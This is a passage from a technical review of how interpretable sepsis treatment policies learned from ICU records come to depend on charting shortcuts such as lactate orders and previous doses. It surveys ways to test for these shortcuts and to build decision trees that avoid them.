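| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises by about 10% |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |

The first two rows are the standard measures, and both favour MedDT, the model that failed. The value comes from fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that trains a model on past records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The models differ by only about 3% in value but more than sevenfold in imitation error.

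Another test lowered blood pressure in ten steps, first alone and then while heart rate and lactate also rose. A sensible policy should increase the vasopressor faster in the second case. HCT-RL did, but MedDT responded almost identically in both. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate were also rising.

These results are good evidence that MedDT responds wrongly to lactate, but weaker evidence of why. The paper's abstract describes a fall in vasopressor dose, but the lactate test measures fluid and vasopressor combined, so less fluid could account for some or all of the fall. No record confirms that dying patients caused the pattern. The two models differ in training as well as inputs, so comparing them can't show that the previous doses caused the wrong response. The lactate and blood pressure results come from one training run of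 each model, and Ren and Liao say that the variation between runs needs more study.

The method also requires knowing how a sound policy should respond to each variable it tests. Guidelines specify which way treatment should move with lactate and blood pressure, but they are less clear about most other variables. Ren and Liao added noise to creatinine on the assumption that a sound policy should barely respond to it, and MedDT responded about twice as strongly as HCT-RL. But a doctor might reasonably give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing, so some response to creatinine could be correct.

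Risk models fail tests of this kind too. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, worked with doctors to generate records of severely ill patients and gave them to models that predict death in hospital. The models missed 66% of the injuries, and some gave none of the generated patients an adequate risk score. An ordinary test set contains few such patients, since only 13.2% of those in their MIMIC-III data died. The inputs also marked which values staff had measured and which a program had filled in. Such a model might therefore underestimate the risk for a patient whose vital signs are collapsing but whose charting pattern is typical of a stable patient, though the study doesn't isolate this cause.

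### Changing the charting and keeping the patient

In the reverse edit, the researcher keeps the lactate value the same and changes only whether, or how recently, staff measured it. This edit is the most directly relevant to charting shortcuts, but none of the three audits by Ren and Liao includes it.

A change in advice can be reasonable, since a fresh result deserves more trust than an old one. But that trust should strengthen whatever the value suggests, so a fresh lactate of 4.0 should make a vasopressor more likely than a stale 4.0, and a fresh 1.0 should make it less likely than a stale 1.0. In the constructed lactate example, treatment was eight times as likely after a normal result as with no test. A tree that responds this way is using the test order as a sign that clinicians were worried.

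Both edits can fail when missing values have been filled in. In the same example, trying lactates of 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 on the unpruned tree would expose the dip in treatment at the median, the value filled in for untested patients. After pruning to a single cut at 2.05, the vasopressor shares are 11% below it and 60% above. Treatment now rises with lactate, as a guideline would want, so the tree passes even though most patients in its lower branch never had their lactate measured. The charting edit can't be made either, because the pruned tree has no charting column.

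Edited records can describe patients who could not exist, because, as Ren and Liao acknowledge, their method assumes each measurement can change independently. If an edit raises lactate to an extreme level but leaves blood acidity normal, the model has no training data for such a patient, and a wrong answer may be weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary patients.

### Testing at a hospital with other ordering habits

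A shortcut that depends on local routine should fail where the routine differs. To test this, the researcher applies the finished tree, unchanged, to another hospital's records and compares the overall score and, particularly usefully, the share of patients in each leaf. If 25% of windows take the "lactate measured" branch at the first hospital and 70% do at the second, although the patients' vital signs are similar, the branch follows the laboratory schedule.

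The most relevant study for sepsis policies is *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, by Nauka and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). Ren and Liao cite it as independent evidence that policies trained in intensive care have problems in new clinical settings. Emergency care is a demanding test for a policy that relies on the last dose, because many patients there have not yet received one.

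Other evidence comes from models that predict sepsis but don't recommend treatment. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (2026) tested a neural network that had performed strongly in internal validation. It did worse on patients from Amsterdam, which the study attributes mainly to differences between the datasets. Training on pooled data from the cohorts helped. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared ways of moving models between three databases with 216,536 stays in total. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on some of the new hospital's data. It consistently did worse than the alternatives.

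A model may perform worse at a second hospital for many reasons, including different patients, drugs or units of measurement, and missing columns. The drop is even harder to interpret for a treatment policy, because a cloned tree predicts what local doctors do, while a risk model predicts death, which means the same in every hospital. If agreement falls from 85% to 70%, the tree may be wrong, or doctors at the second hospital may treat patients differently. A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because doctors at both hospitals may order lactate when they are worried.

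The choice of second hospital therefore matters. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same medical centre in Boston, so moving from one to the other, as Ren and Liao did, tests a change of period and recording more than a change of institution. Comparing the months before and after a hospital introduced routine lactate tests would be sharper, because the staff would be the same and the patients similar. Failing that, researchers can imitate a unit that tests less by deleting results at random from the test records, but they can't imitate one that tests more, because the unmeasured values are unknown.

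### Running the policy where the truth is known

Only a simulator can show, without putting patients at risk, what happens after a policy's advice takes effect. Frost and colleagues used one to measure the damage time windows do and to check whether off-policy evaluation would have detected it.

The main experiment used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies. Each virtual patient in the simulator has its own set of physiological parameters. The experiment used 30 patients, with 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A policy set the insulin infusion for up to 48 hours. The researchers altered the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours, roughly as it would on a busy ward. They then trained an agent in the simulator to act as a competent but imperfect clinician,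 and recorded ten million steps of its treatment.

They made four versions of this one set of records. One kept the natural decision times, one treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and two averaged the records into windows of two or four hours. The windowed versions used the corrected pairing, which matches each action with observations from the window before it. They trained neural-network policies on each version with behaviour cloning and two standard offline reinforcement learning methods, with 50 training runs for each combination of version and method. They then ran the policies on the test patients in the simulator.

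For the two reinforcement learning methods, policies trained with natural decision times performed best and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Performance fell as the windows widened. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician whose records it learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records. The cloned policies were especially unsafe. With windowed training data, nearly all their simulated stays ended early because glucose reached a dangerous extreme. Live performance was very similar in the gridworld, a simple game in which an agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava.

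In the diabetes simulator, Frost and colleagues also ran fitted Q-evaluation on each version of the records and compared its predictions with the actual results of the policies from the two reinforcement learning methods. The predictions were reasonably accurate for the unprocessed and ten-minute versions. For the windowed versions, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, but the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. Frost and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms finding actions that look excellent in the windowed records, which an evaluation trained on the same records rates just as highly. This is the clearest demonstration that a policy can pass an evaluation on data prepared in the same way as its training data and still fail in use.

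The simulation tests only one fault. Glucose was available every ten minutes for every virtual patient, so there were no test orders or missing values for a policy to exploit. Decision times were random and did not depend on how ill the patient was. Frost and colleagues list this as a limitation because real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The size of the loss may differ in sepsis.

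A simulator test also depends on where the simulator's dynamics come from. The diabetes simulator models how each patient's body handles glucose and insulin. The sepsis simulator in which Gross tested a policy takes its probabilities from MIMIC-III. If clinicians there withheld a drug from dying patients for unrecorded reasons, withholding it makes death more likely in the simulator. A policy can be provably optimal in that simulator because it has learned the confounding.

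To test charting shortcuts, the simulator would need to model how staff decide whom to test. Simulated doctors would order a lactate test when a hidden illness worsens, and a tree would learn from their records. The researcher would then switch the simulated ward to routine testing and count the deaths. Groenwold's simulation did something similar for a risk model. Because the researcher writes the rule that decides who gets tested, such an experiment could also show which simpler tests would have detected the tree's shortcut before the switch.

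## How can a tree be built so that it does not depend on them?

If a tree relies on lactate orders or on the last dose, a developer can change it in several ways. They all assume that each row's state comes from the window before the action, because changing the model cannot fix rows that mix state and action.

Deleting the charting and past-treatment columns and growing the tree again leaves substitutes behind, such as the SOFA points that reveal a running infusion. Deleting these columns can also do more harm than the shortcut did, because the researcher may need them to compare treated and untreated patients fairly.

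In the earlier example, staff order a lactate test for exactly the 400 of 1,000 patients who worry the clinicians. Treatment lowers mortality from 40% to 30% among those 400 but raises it from 10% to 15% among the other 600. Suppose also that blood pressure was low in 320 of the 400 and 60 of the 600, and had no further influence on treatment or survival.

Without the order column, the researcher sees that 29.6% of treated patients with low pressure died, against 27.9% of untreated ones. Among patients with normal pressure, 22.9% of the treated and 11.2% of the untreated died. Treatment looks harmful in both groups, so a tree trained on survival treats nobody, and 220 of the 1,000 patients die.

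### Adjusting for a feature but barring it from the tree

The researcher can instead use the lactate order to estimate what treatment does, and then leave it off the list of variables on which the tree may split. For a single decision, the method works like this:

1. Sort the columns into two sets. The adjustment set $X$ contains everything the staff knew that may have influenced both treatment and survival, including test orders and measurement counts. The smaller set $V$ contains the variables that the tree may use.
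2. With all of $X$, fit one model of the probability that clinicians treated a patient, $\hat{e}(X)$, and another of the probability of survival with and without treatment, $\hat{m}(X,1)$ and $\hat{m}(X,0)$. Each patient's predictions come from models fitted to other patients.
3. Combine the predictions with the patient's actual outcome into a score for the benefit of treatment.
4. Search for the small tree that gains most from these scores, using only the variables in $V$.

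The score in the third step is

$$\hat{\Gamma}_i = \hat{m}(X_i,1) - \hat{m}(X_i,0) + \left(\frac{A_i}{\hat{e}(X_i)} - \frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)}\right)\left(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i,A_i)\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if clinicians treated patient *i*, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient survived. The last term corrects the predicted benefit using the patient's actual outcome. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because its average is correct if either of the two models is correct.

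A treated patient with a lactate order has a treatment probability of 0.75 and predicted survival of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without. The score is 0.10 + 0.30/0.75 = 0.50 if the patient survives and 0.10 − 0.70/0.75 = −0.83 if the patient dies. Since 70% of such patients survive, the average score is 0.10, which is the true benefit.

Averaged over everyone with low pressure, the benefit is 7.6 percentage points. Among patients with normal pressure, treatment does 3.1 points of harm. The tree therefore treats patients with low pressure:

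| What the researcher did with the lactate order | Resulting rule | Deaths under the old testing habits | Deaths once everyone gets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted it | Treat nobody | 220 | 220 |
| Adjusted for it and let the tree use it | Treat if ordered | 180 | 210 |
| Adjusted for it and barred it from the tree | Treat if pressure is low | 191 | 191 |

With the bar, 11 more patients die while the testing habits last, and 19 fewer die once they change. This result depends on $V$ containing a good replacement. If low pressure were equally common in both groups, the tree would find a small average benefit for everybody and treat all 1,000 patients, and 210 would die.

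### Who uses this method, and what it needs

The theory comes largely from economics. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, allow for policies that must be trees on a few easily observed characteristics, and they bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one allowed. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, study predictions rather than treatment rules. They use "runtime confounding" to mean that the historical data contain every relevant factor, but the finished model cannot or should not use some of them. Their doubly robust procedure often beat the alternatives. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) adds prediction intervals for the same situation, which would matter in a hospital that does not record the excluded variable.

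*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) built a two-level tree to decide which children to offer places in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families. It estimated the scores from the full set of background variables but let the tree use only four: family income, the mother's score on an aptitude test, birth weight, and weight at preschool entry. *Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* grew a tree for treating finger amputations from "tailoring variables" and adjusted using a separate model of who got which treatment. It analysed only patients with complete records, so its tree has the same hidden entry condition as POETREE's antibiotic tree.

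None of this work concerns sepsis, and intensive-care records would make the method harder to apply in several ways. The scores are right only if $X$ contains every confounder. *Automatic Doubly Robust Forests* (2024) notes that a large adjustment set makes this more plausible, which is the reason to include charting features in $X$. Researchers can also allow for confounders that remain unrecorded. The education study uses a number Λ for how strongly unrecorded factors may have influenced who got the programme, where 1 means not at all. At Λ = 1, the best tree offered Head Start to nobody. At 3.6, a value calibrated to the data, it offered places to a disadvantaged group and left most children out. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) searches directly for trees that are robust to unrecorded confounding. If a plausible amount of unrecorded confounding can change a two-level tree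 this much, a sepsis tree without such an analysis deserves little trust.

This method handles the strongest shortcuts worst, because a feature that predicts treatment very well is also hard to adjust for. If clinicians treated 98% of the patients who had an order, each untreated patient among them would count fifty times in the correction, and a few deaths would determine the estimate. The education study limits the estimated probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95, which makes the scores more stable but adds some bias.

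The researcher also has to choose $V$ by hand. Limiting a rule's size does not replace this choice. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016) allows at most two variables in each clause, but one of them could be a lactate order. Automatic selection does not replace it either. The method in *Variable Selection in Regression-based Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Bian, Moodie and colleagues, 2021) is designed to select variables that help to tailor treatment, and in the example above the order is the most useful of these. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) first splits patients into groups in which treated and untreated people are comparable, then grows the treatment rule inside each group. The balancing splits stay in the diagram, so readers can see the adjustment, but new patients then follow branches that may depend on charting.

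### Many decisions in a row

Sepsis treatment involves a decision in every time window, and each dose changes the blood pressure that guides the next dose. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* calls this treatment-affected time-varying confounding and lists special methods for handling it, including weighting patients by the inverse probability of the treatment they received.

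The researcher can build the trees by backward induction, starting at the last time window. The scores there use the full history, but the tree uses only the allowed variables. Each patient's estimated outcome under that tree then serves as the outcome for the window before. When some columns are barred, this method may miss the best sequence of trees, because the best last tree depends on how many worrying patients have each blood pressure, and the earlier trees change that number. Splitting the data among 25 dose combinations thins it further. *Doubly Robust Fusion of Many Treatments for Policy Learning* (2025) merges treatments into groups before searching for a tree. This would help, but it would make the advice coarser.

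Excluding charting features from the tree works better than excluding past treatment. *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) calls a rule static if it ignores earlier treatments and outcomes. A static rule for vasopressors would treat a blood pressure of 70 maintained by a drug the same as a pressure of 70 without one. The previous dose should therefore stay in $V$, and developers need another way to keep the tree from relying on it and ignoring the other features.

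### One tree for whether to change and another for what to change to

Matsson and colleagues looked for such a way in records of 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who chose with their doctors among eight drug options at visits months apart. Because the previous drug had dominated their ordinary arthritis tree, they fitted one tree to predict whether the treatment changes and a second, trained only on visits where it did change, to predict the new treatment. The two combine as follows:

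$$P(A_t = k) = \begin{cases} 1 - p_s & \text{if } k \text{ is the previous treatment} \\ p_s\, q(k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_s$ is the first tree's probability of a change, and $q(k)$ is the second tree's probability for treatment $k$ after removing the previous treatment and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a patient is taking drug A and the probability of a change is 10%. If the second tree gives A 40%, B 36% and C 24%, removing A and rescaling gives B 60% and C 40%. The final probabilities are 90% for A, 6% for B and 4% for C.

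They also tried adding a third tree for the first decision alone, since most arthritis patients start on the same class of drug, a TNF inhibitor. These are the average AUROCs over 50 random divisions of the data:

| Model | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 92.0 | 86.9 |
| Separate trees for whether and what to change | 92.8 | 86.0 |
| The same, plus a tree for the first decision | 94.9 | 86.8 |
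| Neural network with the full history | 91.8 | 88.1 |

In arthritis, the three trees together outperformed the neural network, and the calibration error fell from 2.7 to 1.3. The tree for the first decision accounted for 2.1 of the 2.9 points gained. Splitting the later decisions between two trees added only 0.8, and in sepsis it lowered the score.

Matsson and colleagues' explanation is that arthritis patients stay on one treatment until the next visit, when the doctor keeps or replaces it, while fluids and vasopressors run continuously. The dose levels probably make this worse. If a nurse pauses a steady infusion of 125 mL an hour for five minutes, the four-hour total drops just below 500 mL, and the record shows a change of level that nobody decided on. Starting and stopping a vasopressor also both count as changes, although they happen for opposite reasons.

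Predicting changes in treatment is more promising for a drug that is simply on or off. In the invented windows with 25 starts and 20 stops, splitting on the previous treatment reduced impurity by 0.218 when the tree predicted the treatment itself, but by only 0.0019 when it predicted whether treatment changed. Suppose pressure was below 65 in 100 of the untreated windows, including 20 of the starts, and in 30 treated windows with no stops. A split on pressure then reduces impurity by 0.0035, so the tree splits on pressure first. Separate trees for starting and stopping, with changes defined from the pump rates, might therefore work better in intensive care than the version in the table. The average AUROC cannot show whether they would, because it obscures performance in the windows where treatment changes.

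The approach does not remove the dependence on past treatment. The previous drug was still a strong signal in the second arthritis tree, where patients on a TNF inhibitor alone mostly moved to a TNF inhibitor combined with a conventional drug. The formula also gives all the remaining probability to the old treatment, so a policy that picks the most common choice continues that treatment unless a change is likely. But the approach does give readers a separate diagram of when doctors change course. In that diagram, patients often switched after a period without drugs or on a conventional drug alone, and more often when the disease was active.

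A separate tree also lets developers adjust the probability of changing treatment. Matsson and colleagues raised it by up to 50 percentage points, and estimated disease activity fell in most versions of the policy, though the estimates became much less certain. They advise checking in every leaf whether the higher probability makes clinical sense. A milder option is to show the clinician several of the most common treatments instead of one. In sepsis, showing three instead of one raised the effective sample size from 64 to 629 and barely changed the estimated value (75.1 against 74.1). This option also leaves the decision to change treatment to the clinician, who can see the patient.

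### Trees that avoid missing values

Charting can also enter a tree through the values used to fill in missing measurements. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, penalise a tree for testing a variable whose value is missing for the patient. They count a tree as relying on missing values for a patient if any test on that patient's path uses one. They choose splits that keep both the prediction error and this reliance low, and a parameter α sets the strength of the penalty.

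In the lactate example, 700 of the 1,000 windows had no test. If the penalty for a split is α times the share of windows missing that measurement, then at α = 0.1 a first split on lactate incurs a penalty of 0.07, more than the 0.061 it gains. The tree would have to start with something that staff always measure, such as blood pressure. If staff tested nearly everyone with low pressure, the tree could split on lactate in that branch with almost no penalty.

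One of their own examples works this way. A tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment began with a brain-scan result that 77% of patients lacked, and reached an AUROC of 0.74. The penalised tree began with a memory and reasoning test and asked for the scan only when that score was low. It reached 0.73 without ever needing a missing value. On four larger comparisons, the plain and penalised trees did as follows:

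| Prediction task | AUROC, plain | AUROC, penalised | Reliance on missing values, plain | Reliance, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of diagnosis in suspected dementia | 72.7 | 74.1 | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Credit risk | 73.8 | 73.8 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Life expectancy of countries | 92.2 | 89.7 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| High blood pressure | 82.3 | 82.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but plain trees relied on few missing values to begin with. Reliance on missing values fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points for trees and 70.2 for random forests. None of the tasks involved intensive care or a choice of treatment.

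The result is still an ordinary, readable tree, and it won't require a lactate value that nobody measured. But the penalty doesn't discourage splits on whether lactate was measured or on the previous dose, because neither column is ever missing. Developers would have to remove the charting columns themselves. They would also have to mark carried-forward and median values as missing, because the penalty has no effect once missing values are filled in.

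The penalised tree also learns the hospital's testing habits in a different way. Stempfle and colleagues note that a tree that follows the order in which doctors request tests will use only values that are likely to be available. If the hospital stops testing lactate in patients with low blood pressure, the lactate split in that branch will have no data, and they acknowledge that such shifts can harm their models. They also expect flags for missing values to predict better when missingness is informative, as it is in intensive care. For future work, they suggest stopping at the first missing value and returning the advice stored at that point, but this would make the advice depend again on which tests were done.

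### Modelling how staff measure

Some researchers do the opposite and build the measurement process into the model. The sepsis network of Liang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt. Its estimated value on MIMIC-III fell from 0.679 to 0.548 when they removed all the features that describe how staff record data. The clinicians' value was 0.528, so those features account for most of the network's estimated gain over clinicians.

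It may also explain why the network scores lower on a database it was not trained on. A version trained on the many hospitals in eICU and applied unchanged to MIMIC-III scored 0.551, about the same as the Boston version without its charting features. A version trained on MIMIC-III scored 0.562 on eICU, against 0.604 for one trained there. Within eICU, a version trained on 146 hospitals scored 0.600 on 62 others, perhaps because the training data covered a wide range of habits. All these scores come from fitted Q-evaluation, which overestimated the value of the windowed policies in the diabetes simulator.

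Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, feed a neural network each value, whether staff measured it, and the time since the last measurement. The network learns to simulate patients, and a policy then trains on both real and simulated stays. On 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, they report an estimated mortality of 14.25%, but the 95% interval printed beside it (14.6% to 17.5%) excludes that estimate. The estimate is also weak because they obtained it by matching the policy's expected reward to a curve of observed mortality. A comparison within the study is more informative. When they replaced the part of the model that handles missing values with an ordinary fill, the two importance-sampling scores they emphasise fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and from 0.19 to 0.14. These drops are about half of the policy's lead over the clinicians.

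A person cannot read either policy. The network of Liang and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters. They can show which phrases in the nursing notes got the most weight, such as "worsening hemodynamic instability", and that notes under two hours old counted for more than older ones, but neither gives a rule for choosing a dose. A doctor could check only the limits taken from sepsis guidelines, such as no high-dose vasopressor before adequate fluid. With these limits, the policy broke the guidelines in 5.3% of cases, down from 13.1% and below the clinicians' 7.9%, and its estimated value fell only to 0.662. A tree distilled from the network would again depend on charting, since a faithful copy would need to split on the measurement counts.

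*Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* gives each observation two weights, one based on how likely the patient was to get that treatment and one on how likely staff were to see the patient at that time. The weights correct the estimate of the rule, which is still a readable regression formula. The study applied the method to British primary-care records to choose between two antidepressants. The method covers a single decision and assumes that recorded characteristics explain when staff see a patient, an assumption that often fails for lactate orders in intensive care.
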